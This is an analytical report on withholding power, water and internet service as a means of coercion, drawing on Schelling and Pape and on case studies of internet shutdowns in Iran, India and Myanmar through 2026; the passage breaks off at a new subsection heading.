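# Cutting off power, water, communications and supplies as coercion without ground forces

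## How cutting off a service can force people to act

Most people get electricity, running water, fuel, transport, and phone and internet connections through networks that someone else runs. Anyone who controls or can break these networks can withhold the service. Governments do this to their own citizens, for instance by ordering telecom companies to switch off mobile internet, and states at war do it to each other with blockades and strikes on power stations. A cutoff is the deliberate withholding of a service. It may come with or without a demand, such as to disperse, surrender a town or sign an agreement.

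Cutting off a service is appealing because it seems to take far fewer resources than occupation. A handful of engineers may be able to switch off the power in a hostile city that would take a great many soldiers to hold. Whether the cutoff really saves resources depends on its purpose, and it is easy to confuse three possible results: the service stops, people lose the ability to do something, such as call a march, or people decide to do what someone demands of them. An outage is easy to confirm, but it is poor evidence that anyone changed their mind.

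On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost their entire power supply. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, published an expert panel's finding that many interacting technical factors caused the collapse, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control. An attacker could hardly have caused a more complete outage, but it didn't coerce anyone because no one had made a demand.

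### Coercion and brute force

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking what you want by brute force from coercing someone into handing it over. Brute force overcomes the other side's strength and succeeds, if at all, at the moment of use. Coercion relies on the power to hurt, and it works best when most of the harm is still to come, because the victim acts to avoid it. Schelling gives the example of an arrest. If a policeman knocks a man out, he then has to carry him to jail, whereas a hold that hurts until the man complies can make him walk there.

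Unlike brute force, coercion works only if victims know what the coercer wants and believe that giving in will bring relief. In Schelling's phrase, the pain has to appear "contingent on his behavior", meaning the victim's. He observed that certain death may stun a person but leaves them no choice to make.

Coercion can aim to keep someone from acting, which is deterrence, or to make them act or stop something already under way, which Schelling named compellence. In *The Art of Commitment*, he explains why compelling is usually harder than deterring. Someone who wants to deter can lay a minefield and wait. Someone who wants to compel generally has to start the pain and keep it up, in a form he can bear himself, until the other side moves. He also has to set a deadline, say how much is enough, and convince the victim that he won't come back for more. Compliance is harder, too, because others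 can see it as giving in. When Fidel Castro turned off the water to the American naval base at Guantánamo, leaving would have been a conspicuous act of submission because he wanted the Americans to go. If an earthquake had cut off the same water, Schelling suggests, they might have found the base too expensive to run and gone home.

Schelling nevertheless thought withholding supplies was a convenient way to compel, because it begins gently and leaves the next move to the other side. A landlord who turns off the water and electricity does not have to manhandle the tenant's family. In June 1945 French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and had announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew from the Aosta Valley. The army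 depended completely on those supplies, and it withdrew. It helped that the demand was unmistakable, that one man could order compliance, and that Truman could resume the supplies.

Professionals mix up these terms too. According to *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military practitioners, a draft American doctrine publication used "compellence" for what Schelling called brute force.

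### Stopping people without persuading them

Schelling's most useful passage for understanding internet shutdowns is an aside about jails. A jail meant to keep criminals from committing crimes succeeds by holding many of them, while one meant to deter crime succeeds when very few people have to be locked up.

A government that switches off mobile data on the morning of a planned march is usually using incapacitation, which means making people unable to act, whatever they would choose. Jailing people to confine them works in a similar way. Organisers who can't reach their followers may fail to gather a crowd, even if every follower still wants to march. Because incapacitation doesn't depend on changing people's choices, it requires no demand, deadline or promise to restore the service, but it also can't deliver anything that depends on the victims' own effort. A shutdown might keep workers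 from coordinating a strike, but it can't make them work.

How a cutoff ends is a clue to whether it was meant to coerce people or only to keep them from organising. A coercer restores the service when the victims comply, and has good reason to announce this in advance. A government that only wants to prevent organising restores it when the danger seems to have passed, and may prefer not to explain itself.

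The same cutoff can also affect different groups in different ways. Schelling's example is the bombing of London in 1940. The bombs were pure pain for Londoners, but for Churchill's government they were a cause of inefficiency, since they made people late for work or afraid to go. A few casualties were not going to change the government's decisions. Similarly, a shutdown could silence protesters while making nearby shopkeepers lose so much trade that they press the protesters to stop. It would then incapacitate the protesters and coerce the shopkeepers, so anyone claiming that "the shutdown worked" would need to specify which group they meant.

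### Punishment and denial

In *Bombing to Win*, Robert Pape (1996) asked what a state should attack to coerce another state. He uses "coercion" to mean what Schelling called compellence, which excludes deterrence. A punishment strategy tries to hurt civilians until they or their government give in, which Pape says can include depriving residents of electricity and water. A denial strategy tries to make the opponent's military plan fail, so that the opponent can't expect to win or keep anything by holding out. Pape also describes a risk strategy, which attacks the same targets as punishment but gradually, so that the victim always has worse to fear. The attacker may go too far and, in Pape's phrase, kill the hostage, since a victim with nothing left to lose gains nothing by yielding. Pape concluded from the record of air campaigns that punishment rarely works.

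Power grids are hard to classify under this scheme. One substation may feed an arms factory, a railway and several thousand flats, so an attacker can call a strike on it denial even though residents experience it as punishment. Schelling had noticed the same ambiguity in the naval blockades of the world wars. Their advocates could say that a blockade would weaken the enemy's forces or that it would make the war unendurable for civilians, without having to choose between the two. *When the world's at stake*, published by War on the Rocks, recounts that later scholars often found Pape's categories too mechanistic. That criticism has some merit for infrastructure that soldiers and civilians share.

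The distinction between denial and punishment is still useful because the two strategies produce different evidence. If a cutoff is working by denial, the opponent's army should run short of something it needs before the government offers concessions. If it is working by punishment, the government should start to bargain while its military plan is still intact.

### When complying pays

Pape put the target's decision into a line of algebra:

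R = B × p(B) − C × p(C)

R is the value of continuing to resist, B is the benefit that resistance protects, and C is the cost of resisting. Each p is the probability of getting the benefit or suffering the cost. The target concedes when R falls below zero. Pape discusses the costs of surrender in words, outside the formula. For people who have lost their power or internet connection, it helps if the formula includes the consequences of giving in, because their decision depends heavily on whether giving in brings the service back.

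The condition below is this report's own illustration and comes from neither author. A person complies if

(r − s) × L > B

where r is the chance of being cut off if they resist, s the chance of being cut off if they comply, L the loss that the cutoff causes and B the value to them of what the coercer demands. The reasoning takes two steps. Someone who resists keeps B and expects to lose r × L. Someone who complies gives up B and still expects to lose s × L. Complying is better when r × L is larger than s × L + B, which rearranges into the condition.

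Suppose the cutoff costs a person 100 and the demand costs them 30.

| Situation | r | s | (r − s) × L | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole area loses service, whatever anyone does | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | No |
| Service mostly comes back for those who comply | 0.9 | 0.2 | 70 | Yes |
| Patchy cutoff, unreliable restoration | 0.5 | 0.3 | 20 | No |

A blanket cutoff, which hits everyone in an area regardless of conduct, leaves this person with an expected loss of 90 whether or not they obey, so it gives them no reason to obey. Making the cutoff more painful doesn't change this, because the gap between r and s is zero and multiplying it by a larger L still gives zero. Schelling's victim facing certain death is the extreme case, with r and s both equal to 1. Severity matters only when r and s differ, as they do under the patchy cutoff, where raising L to 200 would bring the left side to 40,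 enough to change the decision. With L at 100 and B at 30, the gap has to be wider than 0.3.

Denial strategies lower the other side of the inequality. The condition assumes that a person who resists is sure to keep B. If resistance has only a probability p of saving it, the right-hand side becomes p × B. At p = 0.5, the threshold drops from 30 to 15, so the patchy cutoff, at 20, is now enough.

A promise to restore power to a whole city once its residents stop sheltering rebels gives each resident little reason to obey. Suppose a million people live there and one person's obedience raises the chance of restoration by one in a million. If the cutoff does a resident 100 units of harm and obeying does 30, the harm from the cutoff would have to exceed 30 million units for obeying to be worthwhile. Residents may come to hate the rebels, the authorities or both, but no resident can accept the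 bargain alone.

A government can accept one because it can concede for everybody. If it signs and the power returns, its s might be 0.2, and it then faces a difference of 70 from the same cutoff that gave each resident nothing to gain by complying. A community small enough to decide together may be in a similar position. Schelling cites Lord Portal, the British air marshal who directed punitive bombing of Arab tribes between the world wars, on the same logic. The airmen had to tell the tribe, in the clearest terms, what it could do instead.

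Governments can still be hard to coerce, because L in a government's calculation is the loss its own members feel or fear, which can be a small fraction of what the public suffers. Schelling warned that the people most sensitive to a threat may hold no authority, and that some rulers have everything to lose by yielding. He wrote that Hitler was uncoercible. Some of Hitler's generals could be coerced, but their plot to remove him failed. So pressure on a population reaches the people in charge only if something connects the two, such as an election, a nervous business elite or an army that might mutiny. B can also grow if the government would have to give in publicly, as happened at Guantánamo.

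The condition leaves out anger and loyalty, which in a real siege could outweigh the factors it includes. Its r and s are also the victim's own estimates, so s will be high if the coercer has a record of broken promises, even when he means what he says.

### Orders, intrusions and missiles

There are three ways to cause a cutoff, and they differ in how well the coercer can undo it. That bears directly on s.

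The simplest way to cut off a service is for a government or owner to order the company that runs the network to switch it off. A second order restores the service. Where the equipment allows it, the operator can cut off some customers and spare others. All this depends on the operator's staff obeying the orders.

An intruder can cut off a service without the operator's consent by breaking into the industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves, and operating it remotely. The intruder may lose that control, however. If staff lock him out and run the equipment by hand, he can no longer use it to cause harm or offer to restore service in exchange for concessions.

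An attacker can destroy infrastructure or blockade supplies from a distance, using missiles, drones, warships or closed borders. Schelling's rule is that an action meant to compel an enemy must be one the coercer can stop or reverse when the enemy complies. A blockading navy can do this by letting the next tanker through. Destruction meets the rule only in part, because an attacker who has burnt out a transformer can offer to spare the next one but cannot reverse the damage already done.

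### How a power cut spreads

Electricity matters more than other services because so many of them run on it. *What happens during a blackout* (2011), written for the German parliament by Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, traced what would follow if several federal states lost power for at least two weeks.

When the power goes out, landline telephones fail at once, and the local exchanges soon after. A charged mobile phone lasts a few days in moderate use, but base stations overload within minutes or soon use up their emergency power. Water utilities need electric pumps to raise groundwater and push it through the pipes. Without them, water flows only by gravity, and homes on high ground get none. Toilets stop flushing, and the pumps that lift sewage often have no backup power. Many homes without electric heating also lose heat, because gas boilers and district heating rely on electric pumps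 and controls. Petrol stations can't pump fuel, so fuel for emergency generators becomes scarce. Shop shelves empty within days. By the end of the first week, Petermann and colleagues expect death or harm to health on a scale that local resources could not handle.

How fast this happens depends largely on backup power, which is often limited. According to *Mobile RAN power resilience* (2025), a study by the British communications regulator Ofcom, about 20% of the country's mobile mast sites could run for at least an hour without mains electricity, and 5% for six hours. Around two thirds of people could still make an emergency call during an outage of up to an hour, partly because phones can make emergency calls through any network's working mast. Norway requires two hours of backup, and four in rural areas. In June 2026 Ofcom clarified what it expects mobile operators to do about power cuts,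 according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

The Iberian blackout tested the larger internet sites. Data centres in Spain and Portugal switched to backup power and kept running, but traffic at four major exchange points, where networks hand data to one another, fell by between 33% and 70%, and the disruption reached networks in Morocco and Angola. Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, point out that the margin was thin. The industry standard requires a data centre to store enough fuel for 12 hours. Power returned after 12 hours in Portugal but 16 in Spain, so a Spanish site with only the minimum and no deliveries would have run out of fuel four hours before power returned.

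In a simulation of failures across the European grid, disabling the 5% most central substations directly cut power to only 0.1% of the places where internet exchanges operate. Once the damage split the grid into separate islands, the share without power rose to between 9% and 52%, depending on which islands could keep running on their own.

This spreading helps a coercer by raising L, but it also pushes s up towards r for people who have already complied or were never party to the dispute, such as the users in Angola, who had nothing to concede to anyone in Spain. It can also keep the demand from reaching people, since a household with no phone, television or internet may never learn what would bring the power back. Petermann and colleagues count battery radios among the most important remaining channels. Spreading also leaves less time to comply. Schelling wrote of blockades that do little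 on the first day and not much more on the second, whereas a city without electricity can lose its phones and much of its water within hours. A cutoff that becomes a catastrophe within a week is poorly suited to a demand that takes weeks to carry out, such as withdrawing from a province or holding a vote.

### The work that may still need people

Ground forces are soldiers, police or militia present among the people being pressured. A cutoff works without ground forces if it gets its result when none are present. Missile crews several hundred kilometres away and technicians in a control room don't count as ground forces, but somebody still has to recruit, pay and trust them, so any accurate tally should list them separately. A government that turns off the internet while its riot police fill the streets is still using ground forces to coerce people.

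Pape's later work, *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), gives some reason to doubt that coercion can work without ground forces. It argues that even with precision weapons, air attack in most circumstances needs intense pressure on the ground, which forces enemy troops to mass where aircraft can hit them. That argument concerns armies in the field and doesn't automatically apply to a city without power. Listing the jobs a cutoff involves, and who does each one, would show whether it applies.

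Somebody has to cut off the service. This may be the operator's own staff, who can refuse or stall, or an intruder or a missile crew.

Somebody may have to guard the sites, because people without water or electricity have a strong motive to break into a pumping station, reconnect a line or smuggle in generators and satellite terminals. How much of this a coercer can tolerate depends on the aim. A few private generators would hardly relieve a city, but people might be able to organise a march with only a few working satellite links.

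Under the condition above, a coercer who wants to reward individuals has to keep s low for those who obey, which requires knowing who they are. The coercer can confirm a payment or a signed law from anywhere, but finding out whether a family has stopped hiding a fugitive has traditionally required informers and searches.

A coercer who promises to restore a service needs crews who can reach the equipment safely and get it running again, because withdrawing the order to cut it off may not be enough. Petermann and colleagues note that after a long outage in Germany, reconnecting the phone and internet networks would mean recharging thousands of battery units and refilling empty fuel tanks.

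## How governments switch off the internet in Iran, India and Myanmar

*Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, by Rosson and Anthonio, lists at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95 of the 2025 shutdowns, India 65 and Iran 11. Rosson and Anthonio compiled the figures for Access Now, a digital-rights organisation that campaigns against shutdowns.

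Iran's small total shows why these counts are a poor guide to severity. A week without mobile data in one township and a blackout of a country of 90 million people each count as one shutdown. Blocking a single messaging app can also count. When a government cuts the internet to prevent exam cheating, Rosson and Anthonio count all the cuts in one exam period as a single shutdown, so Iraq's six exam shutdowns in 2025 cover 36 nationwide cuts and 16 more in Iraqi Kurdistan.

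The counts also miss shutdowns that nobody manages to report, and these are most likely in a war zone with no working phones. India's total may be more complete than most because Indian law requires officials to publish their shutdown orders. Elsewhere, governments publicly acknowledged only about a third of the shutdowns they imposed during protests.

### Routes and filters

A government can close a country's connection to the world in two ways, and the choice determines whether it can make exceptions.

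Every network on the internet announces routes to its neighbours, listing the blocks of addresses it can deliver data to, and the neighbours pass these announcements on. If a network withdraws its routes, other networks no longer have a path to those addresses, and everyone who uses them goes offline together. Filtering leaves the routes in place, but equipment at the border inspects the traffic and discards whatever the government wants to block, while letting the rest through.

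*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes how Iran's filter works in ordinary times. When someone looks up the address of a banned site, the filter returns the address of a block page instead. It also reads the site name that a browser sends unencrypted at the start of a secure connection, and breaks the connection if the name is on the banned list. It drops some of the traffic that virtual private networks (VPNs) depend on. A VPN encrypts a user's data and sends it to a server abroad, so that the filter can't see which sites the user visits.

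Such a filter needs a place where traffic comes together. Iran has two international gateways. The state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC) carries the vast majority of the traffic, and a research institute known as IPM mainly serves universities.

The National Information Network, Iran's state-run domestic network, sits behind the gateways. In *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (2026), Madory, director of internet analysis at the American network-measurement company Kentik, recalls mapping it from the inside in 2012 with the researcher Collin Anderson. They found that it used a range of private addresses that the public internet doesn't carry. Devices on it could reach one another but could not receive connections from abroad, so banks and local apps could in principle keep running when the country was cut off from the global internet.

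### How Iran's methods changed, 2019–2025

In November 2019 a rise in petrol prices set off protests in Iran, and the authorities cut off mobile and fixed-line internet access for about six days, mainly by withdrawing routes. The method varied between providers. The domestic network stayed at least partly available.

The Iranian authorities were more sparing in September 2022, during the protests that followed the death of Mahsa Amini. For about two weeks they imposed nightly curfews on mobile networks, roughly 100 hours in total, and left fixed lines on. Fixed-line traffic rose during the curfews, according to Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran’s 2026 Shutdown* (2026), which suggests that some people switched to fixed lines. Filterwatch is a project of the Miaan Group, a human-rights organisation based in the United States, and relies partly on reports from users inside Iran.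 Madory, writing with Peter Micek of Access Now, argued at the time that curfews reduce the harm a shutdown does to the government and so make it easier to repeat.

In June 2025, during a twelve-day war with Israel, Iran cut its international traffic by about 90%. The government said it was protecting the country from Israeli cyberattacks. TIC's gateway let through only certain kinds of traffic and blocked most foreign services, but Iran withdrew no routes, so the country still looked connected to monitors that track them. Circumvention tools still worked for many people, and Aceto and colleagues report that millions kept some access to the outside world.

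### The night of 8 January 2026

Protests over the economy began in Iran on 28 December 2025. For the first eleven days the authorities disrupted the internet locally, in places such as Tehran's Grand Bazaar and the streets around its universities. Sometimes fixed lines failed while mobile data worked, and sometimes phones showed a connection but no app would load. These cuts were too small to show up in national traffic figures, so we know about them from users' reports.

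On 8 January the protests grew sharply, and the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's highest security body, ordered TIC to cut off the whole country. Aceto and colleagues used public measurements and an international carrier's records to reconstruct the hours after the order, listed below in Tehran time.

At 3:12 pm TIC began withdrawing its routes for IPv6, the newer of the internet's two addressing systems. Few people would have noticed, because IPv6 accounts for less than 1% of the traffic into Iran by volume. Filterwatch believes the authorities wanted to push users onto IPv4, the older system, which Iran's filters handle better. That is plausible but hard to confirm. Whatever the reason, the withdrawal gave nearly five hours' warning of the shutdown.

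IPv4 traffic began to fall at 8 pm and had almost stopped by 10:15 pm. At 10:30 pm TIC also disconnected from several foreign carriers, including Russia's Rostelecom.

Throughout the shutdown, about 98% of Iran's IPv4 addresses stayed routed, so networks abroad still had a path to them, but filters at the border discarded the traffic. Madory contrasts this with Egypt in January 2011, which became completely unreachable when its networks withdrew their routes. Because Iran kept its routes, it could reconnect chosen users at any time. On 9 January, universities got several hours of access through IPM.

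The authorities cut off more of Iran's domestic communications than they had in earlier shutdowns. Filterwatch's *Total Blackout* (2026) describes cuts to the domestic network, landlines and even the privileged SIM cards that officials use. The domestic cut can't have been complete, because Filterwatch reports that hundreds of thousands of people exchanged messages during the blackout through an app that ran on servers inside Iran. Smuggled terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, connected thousands more to the outside world.

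Filterwatch names the Khatam al-Anbia Headquarters of the Revolutionary Guards as the body that carried out the shutdown order, while the National Cyberspace Centre coordinated the security forces and private internet providers. The communications ministry followed instructions. During the shutdown, the authorities removed Alireza Rafiei, the chief executive of the mobile operator Irancell. Public reports suggested that he had resisted the order, but industry insiders told Filterwatch that he had disagreed only about the technical method. His successor has close ties to the defence ministry.

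Service returned in stages, which Filterwatch pieced together from measurements and users' reports:

| Date in January | What came back |
|---|---|
| 15–16 | Text messages within Iran |
| 16 | Connections for newsrooms and some businesses |
| 17 | Domestic platforms, such as the ride-hailing app Snapp |
| 18 | Google Search and Google Images |
| 24 | Google Maps and the Firefox browser |
| 27 | Most networks, with heavy filtering |

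Aceto and colleagues put the shutdown at about ten days, counting to the first signs of recovery on 18 January. But people who needed an ordinary connection went without one until at least 27 January, and on 12 February traffic was still only 59% of its earlier level.

The government did not offer to restore service if protesters went home, so the January blackout was incapacitation in the sense used earlier. The system that replaced it also gave some Iranians a reason to obey.

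### The allowlist and the wartime shutdown

Before January, Iran's filters blocked only traffic that matched a list of banned sites and services. Afterwards, they increasingly used an allowlist, a list of users or sites that officials had approved, and blocked everything else.

Iran's whitelist has two layers. The first is a set of services that anyone may use, which by late January included search engines, app stores, Gmail, Google Maps, ChatGPT and PlayStation. Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and X still required circumvention tools. The second layer is for approved people. Officials, state journalists and other favoured users have "white" SIM cards with unfiltered access. Merchants who applied through the Tehran Chamber of Commerce had to prove their identity in person, register a fixed internet address and sign a pledge not to misuse the connection.

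The allowlist was ready when the United States and Israel began air strikes on 28 February. Madory (2026), in *Iran's Internet Blackout*, dates the start of the new shutdown to 07:06 UTC, 10:36 am in Tehran. Within a day, the country's connectivity had fallen to about 1% of its usual level. This time the domestic network stayed on, according to Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026). Some of the disruption after 1 March may have come from physical damage instead of government orders.

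A little international traffic continued, and Madory found that it grew far above January's level because many more people now had exemptions. In early March a government spokesperson said access was going to those who could "carry the voice of the government further". Mobile operators also began selling a service called Internet Pro to approved customers. Its special SIM card cost more than 2 million tomans, about $11, and buyers had to prove their identity. The security council had approved the plan in February, ABC 17 News reported, although President Masoud Pezeshkian's government said it opposed tiered access. DW's *In Iran, internet access becomes a luxury for the few* (2026) adds that the service had a daily limit on foreign traffic.

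Internet Pro was a new version of an older idea. Filterwatch (2026) traces that idea through years of resolutions by the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, under names such as "Tiered Internet" and "Legal VPN". These plans all aimed to keep the public on the domestic network while sparing the government, businesses and universities the worst damage.

An allowlist lets some people stay online during a cutoff, which can give them a reason to obey that a blanket cutoff does not. A merchant who has signed a conduct pledge has a connection that his neighbours lack, and he can lose it if he breaks the pledge. Police threats worked similarly. During the wartime shutdown, some people received texts from a sender called "POLICE" warning that they would be prosecuted and have their phone lines blocked if they repeatedly tried to reach the international internet.

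There is less evidence that the threat of losing access changed anyone's conduct. Filterwatch cites Jamaran, a news channel linked to the office of Hassan Khomeini, a grandson of the Islamic Republic's founder. Jamaran resumed posting on 13 January, the same day Hassan Khomeini publicly condemned the protests. The timing alone doesn't show whether he spoke out to get the channel back or because he meant it.

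### Reopening, and what the shutdown cost

The wartime shutdown, which a single order had imposed within hours, lasted 88 days. Institutions quarrelled openly for weeks over ending it. On 12 May Pezeshkian set up a special committee on internet policy, and on 25 May, with 11 of its 15 members present, it voted 9 to 2 to restore access. Reconnection began the next day. Opponents had already complained to an administrative court, which ordered the committee's decisions suspended, but the reopening went ahead. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) also reports that state television gave airtime to a legal expert who argued that only the Supreme Leader could approve a full restoration.

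Estimates of the cost are rough because nobody can observe the sales that would otherwise have taken place. Filterwatch cites about 5 trillion tomans a day for January. Independent Persian reported that NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet outages, estimated direct losses of $3.287 billion for the 88 days from February, or about $37 million a day. At the exchange rate Independent Persian used, the January figure is about $29 million a day, so the two estimates are at least of the same order of magnitude.

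The cost of $37 million a day averages about 40 cents for each of Iran's 90 million people, but it fell much more heavily on some. Iran's communications minister has acknowledged that around 10 million Iranians depend on the digital economy. In a survey that the president's office released in May, 47.5% of respondents reported harm to their business or income, and 8.2% wanted to keep the existing restrictions.

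Filterwatch thinks economic losses helped to end the January blackout, along with unrest and foreign pressure. Yet the second shutdown lasted almost nine times as long, probably at a higher daily cost. The war is one explanation, and the allowlist may be another. Madory argues that each exemption relieves some of the pressure on the government to end the shutdown. Those most able to complain to ministers, such as large companies and senior academics, were also among the most likely to get an exemption. The people who ordered the shutdown may therefore have found its consequences bearable, even though the country's losses were large.

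*Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access* quotes Iran's deputy communications minister, Ehsan Chitsaz, as saying in May that the country could not copy China's self-contained internet. China has more than a billion people and a huge domestic market to sustain it. Chitsaz also said that long shutdowns are themselves a threat to national security.

### Access in Iran in late 2026

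Iran's government announced that it was restoring the internet to its condition before January. By 28 May, one monitoring service put network capacity at 86% of its earlier level, but Kentik found that traffic had reached only about 60%. More devices were online, but each could exchange very little data. ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) concluded on 5 June that access had not really been restored, citing very slow connections and VPNs that no longer worked or cost too much.

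Conditions were still poor two months later. Filterwatch's *A Fraying Connection* (2026) cites a government-commissioned survey from June in which users spent an average of 4 hours and 3 minutes a day online, 39% below the global average. About three quarters of users relied on VPNs or similar tools, and 71.5% still used foreign social media. So the policy of moving people onto domestic platforms had largely failed, even after two national shutdowns in six months.

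Lawmakers have since sought tighter control. RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill* described a draft law in September that critics said resembled one abandoned after a public outcry. In late October, a parliamentary committee was reviewing internet controls, according to *Iranian Regime's Parliament Moves to Tighten Internet Controls* (Galestan, 2026), which appeared on an opposition group's website and cites the Tehran newspaper *Etemad*. On 1 December, *Iran's Internet* (Novak, 2026), published by another outlet hostile to the government, described rising prices, restricted access and a lucrative black market in VPNs. Iran was thus online at the end of 2026, but most people's connections were worse and more expensive than a year earlier.

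### India: a signature in the home department

Internet shutdowns in India cover a district, a group of districts or a state, and most affect only mobile data. The government has never switched off the whole country. India has no equivalent of TIC's gateway. Private companies run most of the networks, and they obey shutdown orders because the law and their licences require it.

India shuts down the internet under the Telecommunications Act of 2023 and the Temporary Suspension of Telecommunication Services Rules, which the central government issued in November 2024 to replace rules from 2017. In a state, the power to order a shutdown belongs to the home secretary, the civil servant who runs the department that oversees the police. If there is no time to reach the home secretary, an authorised official of at least joint secretary rank can sign the order, but it lapses unless the home secretary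 confirms it within 24 hours. A police officer of at least superintendent rank then delivers the order to a designated contact at each operator. The operators' engineers disable data on the masts that serve the area and usually leave voice calls working.

The 2024 rules require a published order that gives reasons, defines the area and lasts no more than 15 days. A review committee must examine it within five days. These safeguards are weaker than they sound, because the committee consists of senior civil servants from the government that issued the order and includes no judge. The 15-day limit applies to each order, so officials can extend a shutdown by signing another. Officials also publish orders inconsistently, and Rosson and Anthonio write only that they must "technically" publish them.

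District officials have also ordered shutdowns on their own. Before 2017 they commonly used Section 144 of the old criminal procedure code, a general power to prevent disorder that dates from colonial rule. Some kept using it after the 2017 rules reserved the decision for home secretaries. An operator that receives such an order has little incentive to dispute which law applies.

Indian authorities used this system to impose a very long shutdown in Kashmir. On the night of 4 August 2019, hours before the central government revoked the region's autonomy, they cut off mobile phones, landlines and the internet. They restored landlines over the following weeks and calls on contract mobiles in October. In January 2020 the Supreme Court ruled in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely and had to publish its suspension orders, but the court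 did not require it to restore the connection. Later that month officials allowed slow 2G mobile data, but only for a list of approved websites, initially 153. They dropped the list in March 2020 and kept most of the region on 2G until 5 February 2021, 550 days after the cutoff began.

Kashmir had an allowlist six years before Iran's became national policy. But it had no central filter like Iran's, so each operator had to enforce the list on its own network, and many people got round it with VPNs.

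The government cut mobile data in Manipur, an Indian state of about three million people, on 3 May 2023, when violence broke out between the Meitei and Kuki communities. It cut fixed broadband the next day and extended the shutdown through a series of orders, most of them for about five days. In late July it allowed fixed lines again, on condition that subscribers used a single registered address, set up no Wi-Fi hotspots and removed any VPN software. Subscribers also had to sign an undertaking and accept responsibility for any misuse of the line. The government restored mobile data on 23 September but cut it again three days later, after photographs of two murdered students circulated. Most of the state did not get mobile data back until December.

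Officials in Manipur also had no central filter, so they made each subscriber responsible for policing their own connection. To check that subscribers had kept their word, officials had to visit homes and offices, which takes far more staff than switching off a mobile mast.

### Myanmar: taking over the operators

When Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, it could not count on the mobile operators to obey. Of the country's four mobile networks, the state owned MPT and the army had a stake in Mytel, but the other two belonged to foreign companies, Telenor of Norway and Ooredoo of Qatar. According to a report in *The New York Times* later that month, soldiers with rifles and wire cutters went to the operators before dawn, ordered technicians to switch off the internet, and cut some cables without knowing what they carried.

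After that, the generals issued written orders. The Telecommunications Law of 2013 lets the communications ministry tell operators to suspend service in an emergency, and the elected government had already used it to cut off the internet in parts of Rakhine and Chin states in 2019. The generals blocked Facebook within days of the coup. In mid-February they began shutting down the internet every night from 1 am to 9 am. They cut off mobile data nationwide in mid-March and wireless broadband in early April, which left only the minority with fixed lines online.

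The foreign owners then left. Telenor said it could not stay without activating interception equipment, which would have conflicted with its values and European sanctions. In March 2022 it completed a sale to the Lebanese group M1, whose local partner had links to the army. Ooredoo completed its sale to a Singapore-registered company in 2024. These sales removed the two operators most likely to question an order or make it public.

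The army restored mobile data in the cities, but in September 2021 it began cutting it off in individual townships where armed resistance was strong, especially in Chin, Sagaing and Magway. These local cuts account for much of Myanmar's high count of shutdowns. Rosson and Anthonio describe one in Tamu township, Sagaing, in January 2025, when local troops cut the internet and phone lines during air strikes on nearby towns. The cutoff was meant to keep residents uninformed, but an aid worker said people now headed for shelters whenever the signal dropped, because they had learned to expect bombs.

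Ordering operators to cut service works only where the network is still running. In Myanmar, resistance groups blew up many Mytel masts in 2021 to deprive the army of revenue, and fighting has since destroyed others. Where shells have destroyed a mast, the army can't restore service to reward a township for submitting. The Myanmar Internet Project, a monitoring group, told Rosson and Anthonio that resistance forces have also imposed their own restrictions.

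People in these areas turned to smuggled Starlink terminals, and so did criminal gangs running online fraud from compounds near the Thai border. In October 2025, after the army raided one of the largest compounds, SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres. The army could seize terminals it found and try to jam the signal in one area, but SpaceX could turn off thousands from another continent and choose them by location. SpaceX said its target was fraud, but it could disconnect a rebel hospital or a town council in the same way.

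Cuts to satellite internet are becoming more common. Rosson and Anthonio counted 14 cuts to low-orbit services in seven countries in 2025, including Iran and Myanmar, up from four cuts in 2024.

### How few people an order needs

No government has published how many people a shutdown takes, but the procedures give a rough idea. An Indian shutdown takes one home secretary, a police officer to deliver the order, a contact at each of a few operators, and the engineers on duty. A few dozen people could probably take a district offline, and most of them would treat it as routine. Iran's order of 8 January also came from a small council, but carrying it out involved TIC, the mobile and landline companies, the private providers and at least two coordinating bodies. Closing the border gateway alone would have taken fewer people. Much of the extra work came from cutting communications within the country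 and then choosing whom to reconnect.

Myanmar used the most force at the start, because soldiers had to stand over the technicians. It needed less once the army or its associates controlled the operators. The exception was territory the army had lost, where it again had to send troops, this time to find terminals, to cut people off. These estimates exclude the police and soldiers on the streets during a shutdown.

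The three governments also needed different things in place beforehand. India needed only licensed operators and a law they would obey, which is enough to cut off all mobile data in one district. Myanmar's generals needed control of all four mobile companies, and it took about three years for both foreign owners to leave. Iran needed the most: a state company carrying nearly all of its international traffic, operators under government control, filters able to sort that traffic, and a domestic network that it had been building since at least 2012. This system let it keep up a shutdown for 88 days while its own officials stayed online.

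## What internet shutdowns do to protest and violence, and the forces beside them

Governments usually justify internet shutdowns by saying they prevent violence and stop false rumours. After Sri Lanka blocked social media following the Easter bombings, Rydzak pointed out in *Shutting down social media does not reduce violence, but rather fuels it* (2019) that no government had ever followed a shutdown with evidence that it protected the public. Researchers have looked for that evidence by matching the dates of shutdowns with records of protests, riots and killings. Their results seem to conflict, with protests falling in Myanmar, rising in India and spreading across Cairo. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers compared shutdowns with different things.

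### Officials cut off the places that worry them

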